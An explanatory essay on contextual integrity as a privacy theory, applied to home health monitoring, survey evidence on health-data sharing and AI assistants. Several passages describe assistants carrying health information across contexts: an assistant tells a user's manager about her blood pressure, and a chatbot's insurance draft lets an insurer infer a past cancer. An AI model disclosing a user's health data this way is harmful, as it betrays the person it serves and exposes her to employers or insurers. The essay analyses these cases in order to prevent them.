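# Contextual Integrity, Remote Health Monitoring Surveys and the Acceptability of AI Data Flows

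## Privacy as appropriate flow, and the question it raises for AI assistants

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, introduced in the law review article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed at length in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the part of social life it belongs to. A patient gives up no privacy when she describes her symptoms to her doctor, but she loses some if the doctor repeats them to her landlord. Researchers have begun to apply the theory to AI assistants, which can carry information from one part of a person's life into another. Surveys on health monitoring at home, in which researchers ask people which data they would share, with whom and in what situation, may offer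 evidence about such assistants.

A woman with high blood pressure puts on a cuff at her kitchen table, and it records 158 over 96. The cuff sends the reading to a nurse at her clinic, who may ring her, ask for a second reading or suggest a change of medication. This is an example of remote health monitoring, in which devices and services collect health data outside the clinic, usually at home, to support care. The US Department of Health and Human Services' patient guide *How can I use remote patient monitoring?* lists blood pressure devices among the common kinds, along with smart scales, glucose monitors and pulse oximeters. Some of these devices send readings to the provider automatically, while others require the patient to enter them.

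The woman also uses an AI assistant, a system built on a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks for her. She has connected it to her health data so that it can explain her results, and to her email so that it can handle routine messages. On Thursday her manager writes to ask why she missed a call. She tells the assistant to answer, and it replies that her blood pressure has been high all week and that a nurse is monitoring it. Something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what, because the message is true, nobody broke into anything, and she switched on both connections herself.

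### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

Nissenbaum's answer begins with contexts, which are spheres of social life, such as health care, work, education or family, each with its own roles, activities, purposes and norms. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) points out that places such as hospitals and schools are associated with certain contexts but do not define them. This applies well to remote monitoring, since a nurse who reads a measurement sent from a patient's kitchen is practising health care as much as one who takes the measurement on a ward.

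Each context has informational norms, which are shared expectations about which flows of information are appropriate. Some are laws and others are customs, and people often notice the customs when someone breaks them. Nissenbaum notes that we do not ask coworkers what they earn, and that we feel let down when a good friend tells others about our marital troubles. Yet a landlord expects a prospective tenant to give details of her finances, and nobody considers this prying.

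To compare a flow with a norm one has to describe it fully, and the theory has a fixed form for doing so. An information flow is a transfer with five parameters, which Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in the online glossary *Privacy in Context*, define in a line each. The data subject is the person the information is about. The sender transmits it and the recipient receives it, each acting in some role. The information type is its subject matter. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or legal duty. The blood pressure reading has by now made three journeys:

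| Parameter | To the nurse | To the assistant | To the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient, through the cuff | The patient, through a health app on her phone | The assistant, writing in her name |
| Recipient | A nurse who is treating her | The assistant and the company that runs it | Her manager |
| Information type | A blood pressure reading | The same reading, now alongside her email | The same reading, now an excuse for an absence |
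| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | A permission she gave in a settings menu | A request to answer an email |

The nurse and the manager receive the same blood pressure reading about the same person, but their roles differ, and so do the conditions under which the information reached them. A description that leaves out those differences, such as "the system shared her blood pressure", fits both cases. Nissenbaum insists on all five parameters for this reason. In two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, descriptions that omitted a parameter were ambiguous, and people filled the gap in different ways.

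The scheme took some years to reach this form. The 2004 article used two kinds of norm, which Zimmer explains with medical examples in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness cover what a person may be expected to reveal in a context, so a patient tells her physician about her body but not her investments. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go afterwards, so the physician may describe the symptoms to another doctor for help with a diagnosis, but leaves out the patient's name. In these terms, the message to the manager breaches a norm of distribution. Excerpts from the later book, *Privacy in Context*, show Nissenbaum describing norms by their actors, information types and transmission principles. The transmission principle was new. It gave a name to conditions such as confidentiality, reciprocity, need and compulsion, which earlier accounts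 had used without treating them as a separate variable.

### Why secrecy and the public/private line do not explain the case

On Nissenbaum's account, the patient gives up no privacy when the nurse sees the reading. The reading would have been useless if it had been kept secret from her. If privacy were secrecy, the nurse's access would be a loss of privacy that the patient trades for better care, and the manager's access would be a further loss of the same kind. Nissenbaum thinks that most talk of trading privacy for security, convenience or public health mistakenly assumes that privacy means stopping the flow of information. She grants that the secrecy view is clear, but complains that it covers very little of what people mean when they object, and that it makes privacy look like an obstacle to almost everything useful.

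Dividing information into public and private works no better. A blood pressure reading is private whether the nurse or the manager is looking at it, so the label cannot distinguish the two cases. The division also fails for public information. Nissenbaum gives the example of court records, which were open to anybody who visited the courthouse. Putting them online changed the recipients and the conditions of access a good deal, even though officials could say that the records had always been public. A video camera in a street similarly removes reciprocity. Passers-by can see one another, but people on camera cannot see who is watching them.

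The third candidate, control, has more appeal because the patient did consent to something. In a 2025 lecture that shares its title with her first article, Nissenbaum objects that privacy notices and consent buttons reduce privacy to one parameter, the transmission principle, and accept only one value for it. A defender of control can answer that the patient agreed to two connections but never to this message, which seems right. But to say what her consent should have covered, the defender has to specify who would receive the reading, in what capacity and for what reason, which fills in most of the five parameters.

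### Assistants and aggregation across contexts

The middle column of the table is awkward because Nissenbaum identifies senders and recipients by their roles. Nurses and managers have roles with known duties, but an assistant that explains test results in the morning and answers work email in the afternoon has no settled role in either context. Unlike a nurse, it also aggregates, in one system, data that a person disclosed in separate contexts.

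The operation is often harmless and is much of what makes assistants useful. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, describes a demonstration of a presenter asking Apple's assistant to plan a party for a football match. Siri took the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's old messages, put the recipe into an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. The steps would be the same if the messages had mentioned a diagnosis instead of cookies. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, describe the general risk that an agent working in one context can bring in information from another context that does not belong there. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as one of the new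 risks of AI agents.

AI assistants already draw on health data. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that US users could connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT. An earlier trial version had kept health in a separate space. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*, the company dropped the separate space after finding that more than 70% of the trial's users continued to have health conversations in the main chat. A member of the product team said it is "hard for people to separate their health from the rest of their life". That is a fair observation about users, but acting on it removed a boundary between contexts. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* now says that people can ask questions that draw on their connected data anywhere in ChatGPT. Before the assistant takes an action in another connected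 service that could disclose health information, further safeguards check that the sharing matches the request, and the assistant may ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. These checks are meant to catch disclosures like the message to the manager.

Information can move between contexts through an assistant's memory as well as through live connections. Many assistants store facts about a user and can draw on them in later conversations. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) discuss a case very close to the blood pressure example, in which a user shares medical information while seeking health advice and the system later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. The fault is that the system moved the information from one context to the other, even though the user may have volunteered it and may even have opted in to the memory feature.

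In their longer and subtler example, a cancer survivor confides in a chatbot about the fear of relapse and later asks it for help with an insurance form. National law entitles the survivor not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues built the case so that each step is lawful on its own. It shows why a description of the information type has to include what a recipient can infer, as well as the words they receive.

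The theory itself may be hard to apply to assistants. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can work in many contexts at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. The norms for the manager's email are clear enough, but it is much less clear that any norm exists yet for the step before it, when the reading enters a system that also holds the woman's correspondence.

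### Acceptable, norm-conforming and justified flows

People who call a data flow "fine" or "creepy" may be answering any of three questions.

One question is whether users accept the flow. A flow is acceptable in this sense if the people asked say they accept it, which is a fact about attitudes that a good survey can establish. Another is whether the flow conforms to existing norms, which is a fact about a society and its practices. Laws, professional codes and settled habits all bear on it, and no individual's opinion decides it. The last question is whether the flow is morally justified, which depends on whether the norms deserve respect and whether a practice that breaks them might be better. Nissenbaum's procedure for such cases weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. She calls a flow appropriate only if it fits legitimate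 norms. In the 2025 lecture, she first defines appropriateness by entrenched norms, calling this a first approximation, and ends with a definition that requires the norms to be justifiable.

These three do not always coincide. Physicians have to report certain infectious diseases to public health officials. A patient may object strongly, yet the report conforms to an established norm, and Nissenbaum thinks it can also be justified because containing disease is one of the purposes of health care. Suppose instead that the woman with the cuff does not mind her manager knowing. Her attitude is relevant, since consent is one possible transmission principle. But it does not show that workplace norms allow managers to receive such readings, much less that they should. If enough of her colleagues volunteered their readings, anyone who didn't would start to look ill. Entrenched norms can also be bad.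 Nissenbaum gives them the benefit of the doubt, but she concedes that a critic may see them as little more than the preferences of the powerful.

Researchers tend to treat the first two questions as one because, if norms are shared expectations, asking people is a sensible way to find them. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on document retrieval with language models, distinguishes earlier work that took its norms from legislation from later work that elicits them through surveys of what a population judges appropriate. Nissenbaum herself presents questions of the form "Is it acceptable for…?" as a way of discovering norms. However, a respondent may report a personal preference instead of an expectation, and may have no expectation about a kind of system that is new to her.

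The inference from survey answers to a judgment about an AI assistant therefore has several steps. People say which monitoring data they would let a service pass on, to whom and on what conditions, as in a Canadian survey of patients and the public. A researcher infers the norms for health data from their answers. Somebody then uses those norms to judge an assistant that holds the same data alongside a person's mail, calendar and work. The answers may be poor evidence of the norms, and the norms may be specific to the relationship between patient and clinic, which the assistant is not part of. Even if the assistant kept to every existing norm, it would be justified only if the norms themselves were justified.

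### Why health is the place to start

This inference is most likely to hold in health care, where the roles and the rules of confidence are old and well understood. Nissenbaum notes that medical professionals have sworn for centuries to keep their patients' conditions secret. This secrecy protects health as well as sparing patients embarrassment or a lost job. Patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their physicians, keep changing doctors or avoid care altogether, which harms their own health and may harm other people's. Her list of those who should not get the information includes prospective employers, advertisers, curious onlookers and the press. People still disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure, and whether doctors should steer patients or follow their wishes. But few other contexts have purposes so widely shared, or norms that lawmakers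 have written down in such detail. When Nissenbaum and her collaborators analysed the privacy rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, they found all five parameters in them.

Home monitoring was also one of the theory's early cases. In the first chapter of her book, Nissenbaum mentions physicians tracking their patients' heart rates as an example of monitoring that need not raise privacy concerns. A few pages later, she discusses sensors in the homes of elderly people who live alone. She sees real benefits in these sensors but worries about their potential for intrusive surveillance.

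How much of this carries over to an assistant is uncertain. OpenAI says Health in ChatGPT is not intended for clinical use or for organisations covered by HIPAA, and it does not offer for that product the contract that lets an outside firm handle patient records on a hospital's behalf. It sells separate products to hospitals and clinicians. The nurse holds a patient's reading under a professional duty of confidence, but when the same reading reaches the patient's own assistant, it is governed by the company's terms and the patient's settings. The clinic's norms may still apply to it there, but showing that they do takes more than pointing to the reading's medical origin.

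## How contextual integrity judges a new flow of information

A new technology usually changes who receives information or the conditions under which it passes. Nissenbaum's theory includes a procedure for judging such changes. An analyst compares the new flow with the norms of its context and, if it does not match them, asks whether the change is still justified. Researchers often leave out this second step. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe that empirical studies identify appropriate flows but rarely use the full framework to evaluate them. Surveys on health monitoring can inform the comparison with norms, so their value for judging an AI assistant depends partly on how much that comparison can settle.

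### Comparing the flow with existing norms

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider divide the comparison into four steps. The analyst identifies the context, describes the flow by its five parameters, finds the norms that govern such flows, and checks the flow against them. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. They call a departure from a norm a breach and the absence of a relevant norm a lacuna. Both require evaluation.

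Gaps in the norms are common. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, contrasts hospitals, courts and stock exchanges, which have many explicit rules about information, with parties and beauty parlours, which have few. New systems also create flows that were impossible before, so people have no settled expectations about them.

When a new flow of information breaches established norms, Nissenbaum calls it a prima facie violation, meaning that the flow looks wrong until somebody shows otherwise. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), which applies the theory to AI development, likewise holds that such a violation is not enough to make something morally objectionable. The violation still matters because established norms have usually had time to accommodate the people they affect. According to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), norms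 in health care serve a purpose such as a healthy population by balancing the goals of doctors, patients and insurers. Anyone who upsets that balance with a new flow needs to justify it.

### Evaluating a departure

The evaluation compares the old flow with the new one in three layers. The analyst first considers the interests of the people affected: what each gains, what each risks, and who gains power over whom. She then considers general moral and political values, including fairness, autonomy, democracy and civil liberties. A change might bring large benefits overall and still be unfair because one group gets them while another bears the risks.

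The last layer concerns the purposes and values of the particular context, and Nissenbaum believes it sets her theory apart from many others. When general principles may not settle a choice between freedom and safety, the purposes of a hospital or an election sometimes can. Ballot secrecy, for example, protects individual voters from intimidation, but it also serves the purpose of the election, which is to register what citizens actually prefer.

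Nissenbaum (2007) explains that a theory of privacy needs this second stage because the systems people argue about usually do some good as well as threaten privacy. Many philosophical theories offer little help with such conflicts, and the affected parties end up fighting for whatever policy suits them.

### A home monitor in place of a clinic visit

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure sees a nurse every three months. Her clinic now proposes to replace most of these visits with a wearable sensor that records day and night. The sensor's maker would store the readings, and the nurse would see them on a screen.

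| Parameter | Clinic visit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient, in person | The patient, through a sensor she wears |
| Recipient | The nurse | The nurse and the company that stores the readings |
| Information type | A blood pressure reading and whatever she mentions | Blood pressure, heart rate, sleep and movement |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, at an appointment | In confidence, automatically and all the time |

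The blood pressure readings that reach the nurse in confidence and for treatment conform to the norms of health care. Sleep and movement data are harder to judge. A nurse may ask a patient how she is sleeping, and the patient may say "fine". Health care probably has no norm yet for whether the nurse may know that the patient got up at three o'clock every night last week, which would leave this part of the flow in a gap in the norms.

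If the company only stores and transmits readings for the clinic, it resembles a laboratory that analyses blood samples. If it also uses them to develop unrelated products, it breaches the expectation that patients' information serves their care. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes how Tian Wang raised this worry about remote monitoring at a June 2026 meeting. Wang proposed differential privacy as a remedy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal very little about any one person.

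The next step is to evaluate the lacuna and the possible breach. The patient makes fewer journeys, and the nurse may notice a dangerous rise weeks before the next appointment. But the patient may feel watched in bed, and the nurse has more alerts to deal with. The clinic also gains a new kind of power, since it can see whether the patient follows its advice. Whether this is fair depends partly on the alternatives. A patient who can still book an appointment has more autonomy than one whose clinic has stopped offering them, and people without reliable internet may receive worse care than before.

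The next step is to consider whether the flow serves the purposes of health care. Nissenbaum's list for the United States includes preventing and curing disease, repairing injury and minimising pain, along with values such as patient autonomy, frugality, equal access and non-discrimination. Earlier detection would serve prevention, and fewer visits might save money. But a patient who dislikes being recorded at night may take the sensor off, so collecting more data could defeat the purpose meant to justify it.

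It would be reasonable to accept the blood pressure readings, and to let the nurse see sleep and movement data only where they bear on treatment and the patient can turn that tracking off. It would also be reasonable to forbid the company's unrelated uses of the data and keep appointments for patients who want them. Another analyst might weigh these things differently, but any verdict depends on facts such as how often monitoring catches trouble early and how many patients abandon the sensor. Those facts can come from clinical studies, but not from a survey asking patients whether they find the sensor acceptable.

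### The theory in symbols

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) translated part of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In its model, people who hold roles send each other messages about someone. Norms determine which messages are allowed, based on the roles, the type of information, and what has happened earlier or must happen later.

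Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, illustrates the notation with an example from HIPAA. Another of that law's rules requires a patient's authorisation before a health care organisation discloses psychotherapy notes. In a simplified form of the notation, it looks like this:

```
send(p1, p2, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)
  ∧ inrole(p1, covered-entity) ∧ inrole(q, patient)
  ∧ attr_in(t, psychotherapy-notes)
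      → in-the-past(authorised(q, p1, p2, m))
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "only if". The formula means that p1 may send p2 a message m containing information of type t about q only if q has already authorised p1 to send it to p2. This applies when p1 is an organisation covered by the law, q is a patient and t is a kind of psychotherapy note. The sender, recipient, subject and information type are before the arrow, and the transmission principle is after it. The actual rule has exceptions. For example, the therapist who wrote the notes may use them to treat the patient.

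This is a negative norm, because it forbids any message that fails its condition. A positive norm permits messages that meet a condition, as when HIPAA allows disclosure for treatment. Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (2011) that a message must satisfy at least one applicable positive norm and every applicable negative norm. A clinic that sends psychotherapy notes to another clinic for treatment satisfies the positive norm, but it violates the negative one if the patient hasn't authorised the disclosure.

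The temporal part allows for duties that must be met later. If a patient arrives in a coma, a hospital may list her in its directory without first offering her the chance to refuse, but it must make the offer as soon as it practicably can. Datta and his collaborators later formalised the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule and wrote a program that checks records of disclosures against it, leaving what it can't decide for people to judge. A computer can compare the dates of an authorisation and a disclosure, but it is harder for it to establish whether a hospital really suspected that a death resulted from a crime, which is a condition of one of HIPAA's permissions to inform the police.

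The formal model only compares flows with norms. Under its combining rule, a message fails the check if no positive norm permits it, so a gap in the norms produces the same result as a breach. This does little harm if somebody then evaluates the flow. Software that treated the failure as final would block useful new practices along with bad ones, and the formula would give no basis for preferring one to the other.

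### Why consent is not enough

Consent is an important part of the rule on psychotherapy notes, but it is only one transmission principle. Nissenbaum also lists confidence, legal duty, a third party's authority, an exchange of information, and sale. In her example of consent working as it should, a mortgage applicant signs a waiver allowing the bank to obtain her credit report. The applicant agrees to something specific because she knows who will receive the report, what kind of report it is and what decision it will inform.

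Most online services rely on notice and consent, in which the company publishes a description of its practices and the user agrees to it. Nissenbaum criticized this arrangement in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) because people do not read privacy policies, do not understand the ones they do read, and could not realistically read them all. Clearer writing would help only a little, since a notice that covered every flow and exception would be too long to read, while a short one would omit details people need to make a sensible decision. Some flows are so complicated that, in her view, only a handful of experts could fully explain them.

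Even if everyone read and understood privacy notices, companies would still choose the purposes stated in them. Privacy codes commonly require a company to state its purposes when it collects data and to keep later uses compatible with them. In comments that preceded the Obama administration's 2012 privacy proposals, AT&T asked for the flexibility to describe uses in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". A purpose that broad places very little restriction on the company and gives users very little information. Nissenbaum concludes that such codes regulate procedure without specifying which purposes are legitimate. She wants norms drawn from each context to limit what a company may collect, with whom it may share the data and on what conditions, whatever its notice says.

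Consent still has value, because a patient is better off if she can switch off the sleep recording. But her agreement to wear the sensor does not settle whether the manufacturer's other uses of the data are fair, or whether the clinic should have made the sensor a condition of treatment.

### From survey answers to a verdict

If 70% of patients in a well-run survey said they would let their clinic pass sensor readings to their employers, that would be some evidence of a norm, but they may have stated only a personal preference. People who recognise a norm also expect others to follow it and feel entitled to complain when someone doesn't. In any case, the majority's answers would not give the clinic the right to send the readings of the other 30%. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Diamantis (2025) quotes Martin and Nissenbaum's own view that popular opinion is "but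 one determinant of legitimate privacy expectations".

People may also accept a data flow because they have no choice. At the 2026 symposium, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty presented interviews with nineteen American high school students about the software their schools use. The students were mostly comfortable with schools collecting academic data, but they could not refuse the software. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report the concern that the students' apparent acceptance was sometimes mere compliance. A patient whose clinic has stopped offering appointments is in a similar position. Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which an organisation deliberately shapes people's expectations, for example through misleading design, until a questionable flow seems normal and a survey would show that people approve of it.

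Norms can also come from specialists or from law. Nissenbaum thinks that specialists in each field, such as health or education, are better equipped than privacy experts to find and articulate its norms. *GoldCoin* (2024), a project that uses HIPAA to ground language models' judgments about information flows, takes its norms from law because social expectations are subjective and hard to define. Both sources have limits, since statutes cover little of the customs of friendship and a profession's norms may serve its own interests.

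In *The Mismeasurement of Privacy* (2012), Louise Barkhuus criticised research on human-computer interaction for treating privacy as a general concern that people have in larger or smaller amounts. She recommended using contextual integrity to study why a particular flow seems appropriate in a particular situation. A survey that specifies all five parameters answers part of this criticism. But if it collects only ratings, it doesn't show why people accept a flow, such as whether they think clinics should work this way or feel they have nothing to hide.

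Even a genuine norm can be wrong. In the mid-twentieth century, many American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer and often told the family instead. A survey of doctors at the time would have found wide acceptance of this practice. Under the procedure Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider describe, the analysis would have ended without any evaluation, because the doctor's silence conformed to the norm. Telling the patient would have breached the norm, and an analyst evaluating that breach could easily have defended it, since patient autonomy is one of the values of health care. An analyst could therefore have used the theory to correct the norm, but the procedure would have called for that evaluation only when somebody proposed to break the norm.

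### Conservatism and slow change

The cancer example shows why critics call the theory conservative. It sets a presumption in favour of existing practice, so innovators must argue for change. Nissenbaum replies that the presumption can be overcome and often should be. New technology has brought better health indicators and cheaper ways to keep in touch, and some of the flows it replaced had become entrenched only because older technology allowed nothing better. This reply works well for the home monitor, because the clinic can point to obvious benefits, but less well for injustices that nobody is proposing to change. Diamantis quotes the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who worries that technology may reinforce existing imbalances of power without violating any entrenched norm and so stay "under the radar".

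Diamantis himself makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the theory permits too much over time. He imagines a neutral judge who applies contextual integrity to disputes between individuals and companies that collect data. A company that changes its practices abruptly provokes protest and loses its case. If it changes them in small steps, each step is close to what people already expect, and their expectations shift to match. The new practice then becomes the standard for judging the next one. Nissenbaum conceded in her 2010 book that the framework appears to offer no protection against such gradual shifts, though she hoped that social contexts would be robust enough to stop a society from giving privacy away bit by bit.

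Diamantis argues that judges' mistakes would make things worse because they would not cancel out, an effect he calls a one-way ratchet. A company can slightly alter a practice that a judge wrongly forbids and try again, but when a judge wrongly allows a practice, people get used to it and it becomes the norm.

Nissenbaum requires norms to be legitimate as well as established, so a defender can argue that an analyst may evaluate a norm that has drifted even if the latest flow conforms to it. That is a fair reading of the theory, but the published procedure ends the analysis once a flow conforms. Someone must also notice the drift, and repeated surveys could help if they showed acceptance rising as a practice spread. A single survey, taken after people have lived with a product for some years, cannot distinguish an old norm from one that the product's makers brought about.

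### Vague contexts and competing values

Diamantis also doubts that two fair-minded people using contextual integrity would reach the same verdict. Nissenbaum likens a search engine to a public library, where patrons expect their reading to remain confidential. Google could reply that its users are consumers of a service, and advertisers and the owners of websites in the results might each describe the situation differently. A search company might even use the library comparison to claim a right to demand identification, since Diamantis had to hand over his driver's licence when he got his son a library card.

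This last argument is too quick. A library has a reason to identify borrowers because it wants its books back, but a search engine lends nothing. The purposes of the context explain why one norm carries over and the other does not. Nissenbaum also does not count a technology, an industry or a business model as a context, so a company cannot declare its app to be a new context with its own norms. But contexts overlap. A college athlete's injury concerns medicine, education and something close to employment. Nissenbaum says she knows no method for resolving conflicts between contexts except to proceed case by case.

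The values in the evaluation raise the same difficulty. The theory does not rank them, so an evaluator must decide how to weigh autonomy against efficiency, security, democracy and the purposes of the context. The sociologist James Rule and the legal scholar Michael Birnhack earlier made versions of this criticism. Prégent (2025) argues against using the theory to evaluate socially disruptive technology, partly because an ill-intentioned evaluator could exploit its indeterminacy. Rival theories are cruder but sometimes give clearer results. For example, under a consent theory, a company violates privacy if it never disclosed a practice. Contextual integrity requires further inquiry, in which the company can pay for better arguments than its customers can.

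How much this criticism matters depends on how the theory is used. Diamantis is predicting what would happen in court, and he allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. A clinic deciding how to set up a home monitor can tolerate some disagreement about values, and listing those values will probably help it decide better. The criticism matters more for anyone who uses the theory to judge a particular product and presents the result as if the five parameters had produced it.

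Diamantis suggests three repairs: giving priority to one party's view of the context, ranking the values, and forbidding certain practices everywhere, even if people become accustomed to them. He suspects that a theory with these changes would no longer be contextual integrity.

### A test of dignity

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, propose something close to the last of these repairs. They start from the capabilities approach, a theory of justice that judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version lists ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, each with a threshold: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Under their proposal, a flow is permissible only if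 it is appropriate to its context and leaves everyone above all ten thresholds. A practice that makes a threshold impossible to reach violates dignity. A practice that impairs a capability in a way that can be remedied is high-risk, and whoever runs it must reduce the risk.

Roemmich and colleagues also make purpose a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum treats it as an optional part of the transmission principle, which makes it easy to overlook. They give the example of Foodinho, a food delivery company whose customers rate their deliveries. If the company uses the ratings to evaluate its service, the flow fits the purposes of a market. The company can also use them to evaluate individual riders. The sender, recipient and information type stay the same, but the flow then helps decide how people earn their living. Datta came to a related conclusion when he and his colleagues formalised HIPAA, because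 the law restricts both the flow of information and the purposes for which organisations use it.

The sixth parameter seems a clear improvement with few drawbacks. The dignity test is more debatable. Its thresholds need as much interpretation as the values Diamantis complains about, and reasonable people will disagree about when surveillance has damaged somebody's capacity for affiliation. The test also sets only a minimum, and many breaches of privacy leave people well above it. The email about the employee's blood pressure to her manager was clearly indiscreet, but unless it put her job at risk, it probably left all ten of her capabilities above their thresholds.

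The dignity test is most useful when expectations change slowly, because its thresholds don't change with them. Roemmich and colleagues discuss employers who use sensor data to estimate workers' fatigue and stress. If such monitoring became common, workers might stop objecting, and a survey might well find that most of them accept it. An evaluator applying the dignity test would still have to ask whether a worker could refuse to wear the sensor and keep the job.

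## What patients and the public say about remote health monitoring

In *Exploring User Perspectives on Data Collection, Data Sharing Preferences, and Privacy Concerns*, Napoli, Molyneaux and colleagues (2025) asked 384 people in Canada about five kinds of data. Each person imagined one of four medical situations and was given a list of eight kinds of recipient. Many surveys are less specific, asking whether people would share "health data" without saying which data or for what illness. The researchers also used contextual integrity to interpret the answers, which makes their survey a good test of how much we can learn about the norms of health care from opinions about home monitoring.

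### Five kinds of data in four situations

Participants read a short description of one of four situations: a fever with a cough, a suspected stroke at home, rehabilitation after heart surgery, or a diagnosis of diabetes. They then rated, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable), how they would feel if technology in their home collected each kind of data. Identifiable video might be used to check the skin for infections, while anonymous video would show only a stick figure, which could still reveal trouble with walking. Audio might detect a fall. Vital signs included heart rate and blood pressure, and wellness and activity data included weight and posture.

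Participants were aged 20 to 93, with a median age of 53, and three quarters were white. Most came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers also took paper questionnaires to libraries and community centres to reach older people, but these supplied only about 5% of the sample.

Participants were most comfortable with wellness and activity data, which averaged 3.8, and least comfortable with identifiable video, which averaged 3.2. A majority was neutral or positive about each of the five kinds of data, but 192 people, exactly half the sample, were uncomfortable with at least one. The majorities may reassure the maker of a device that collects one kind of data, such as a blood pressure cuff, but the 192 matter more to someone designing a system that collects all five.

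| Kind of data | Had a concern about its collection | Would share it with at least one recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable video | 32% | 65% |
| Audio | 24% | 75% |
| Anonymous video | 21% | 75% |
| Vital signs | 18% | 77% |
| Wellness and activity | 15% | 81% |

The researchers asked the 192 uncomfortable participants for their reasons. The most common was that somebody might misuse the information, which 34% of the whole sample chose, or about two thirds of those who saw the question. Protection in storage worried 29%, and only 20% said they did not want people to know the information. This fits Nissenbaum's view that privacy is about more than secrecy, since people worried more about what would later happen to the data than about anyone knowing it. But the questionnaire did not define misuse, so one person may have had hackers in mind and another an insurance company.

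Napoli and colleagues suggest that people object to video partly because it is unfamiliar in health care. Many people already track their pulse or glucose, but few send their doctor video from inside their home. If so, some of the discomfort reflects the absence of a norm and might fade as cameras became common, whether or not they deserved acceptance. The researchers also mention growing public awareness of video surveillance and deepfakes, which might lead people to object even after medical cameras became familiar.

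### Circles of recipients

Participants who were neutral or comfortable about a kind of data then chose the people and organisations they would share it with. They chose healthcare providers most often (83%), followed by immediate family (62%), household members (39%), extended family (25%), device manufacturers (24%), friends (21%), government or non-profit organisations (21%) and neighbours (13%). These figures cover only the 363 people who answered online, because the paper version had a shorter sharing question.

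Napoli and colleagues place recipients of health data in concentric circles, with healthcare providers at the centre, then immediate family, then household members. Friends, neighbours, manufacturers, government and non-profits share the outermost circle. The researchers' explanation is that people share data with those who can directly help their health. A company in the outermost circle might therefore persuade more people to share by explaining how its access would improve their care.

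Other surveys have found a similar order. *Determinants of American Adults Use of Digital Health and Willingness to Share* analyses US national survey data in which more people would share digital health data with a provider than with family, and more with family than with friends. Nicholas (2019), in *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives on Sharing*, reports that 211 people in a study of phone sensors for mental health care were more comfortable sharing with their doctor than with relatives. Aldekhyyel, Shagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Willingness to Share Smartwatch-Generated Health Data Among a Sample of Adults*, found the same preference among 168 smartwatch owners recruited at a large public venue in Riyadh.

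| Survey | Who answered | Doctor or other provider | Family | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoli and colleagues | 363 people in Canada | 83% | 62% (immediate family) | 21% |
| *Determinants of American Adults Use of Digital Health and Willingness to Share* | US adults | 81% | 75% | 58% |
| Nicholas, sleep data only | 211 people in a phone-sensor study | 89% | 64% | Not asked |
| Aldekhyyel and colleagues | 168 smartwatch owners in Riyadh | 59% | 39% (family and friends together) | |

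The ranking of recipients varies much less between surveys than the percentages do. Friends score 58% in the American data and 21% in the Canadian survey, but Canadians are unlikely to be that much warier of their friends. The questions covered different data and used different wording. A figure such as "62% would share with immediate family" therefore means little by itself, but the ranking of family below doctors may be a general finding.

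The circles may still mislead in two ways. They suggest that anyone who would share with an outer circle would also share with the inner ones, which the percentages do not show. Some people would rather tell a friend about an illness than tell their mother. The circles also use the same order for all data. In Nicholas's results, people were far more comfortable putting sleep data into their electronic health record (87%) than giving it to family (64%), but about equally comfortable sharing call and text logs with either (52% for the record and 55% for family). Sleep data seems to belong in a health record, but a relative may have as much claim as a hospital to know whom someone calls.

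Napoli and colleagues published percentages by recipient and by kind of data, but not for combinations of the two. In their survey, 24% would share something with a device manufacturer, but readers can't tell whether those people meant their step count or video of their bedroom. This makes it harder to infer norms from the survey.

### Who answered the sharing questions

Aldekhyyel and colleagues emphasise that 95% would share with healthcare providers and 63% with family and friends, but those figures cover only the 104 owners who were willing to share at all. The Riyadh percentages in the table are lower, at 59% and 39%, because they cover all 168 owners.

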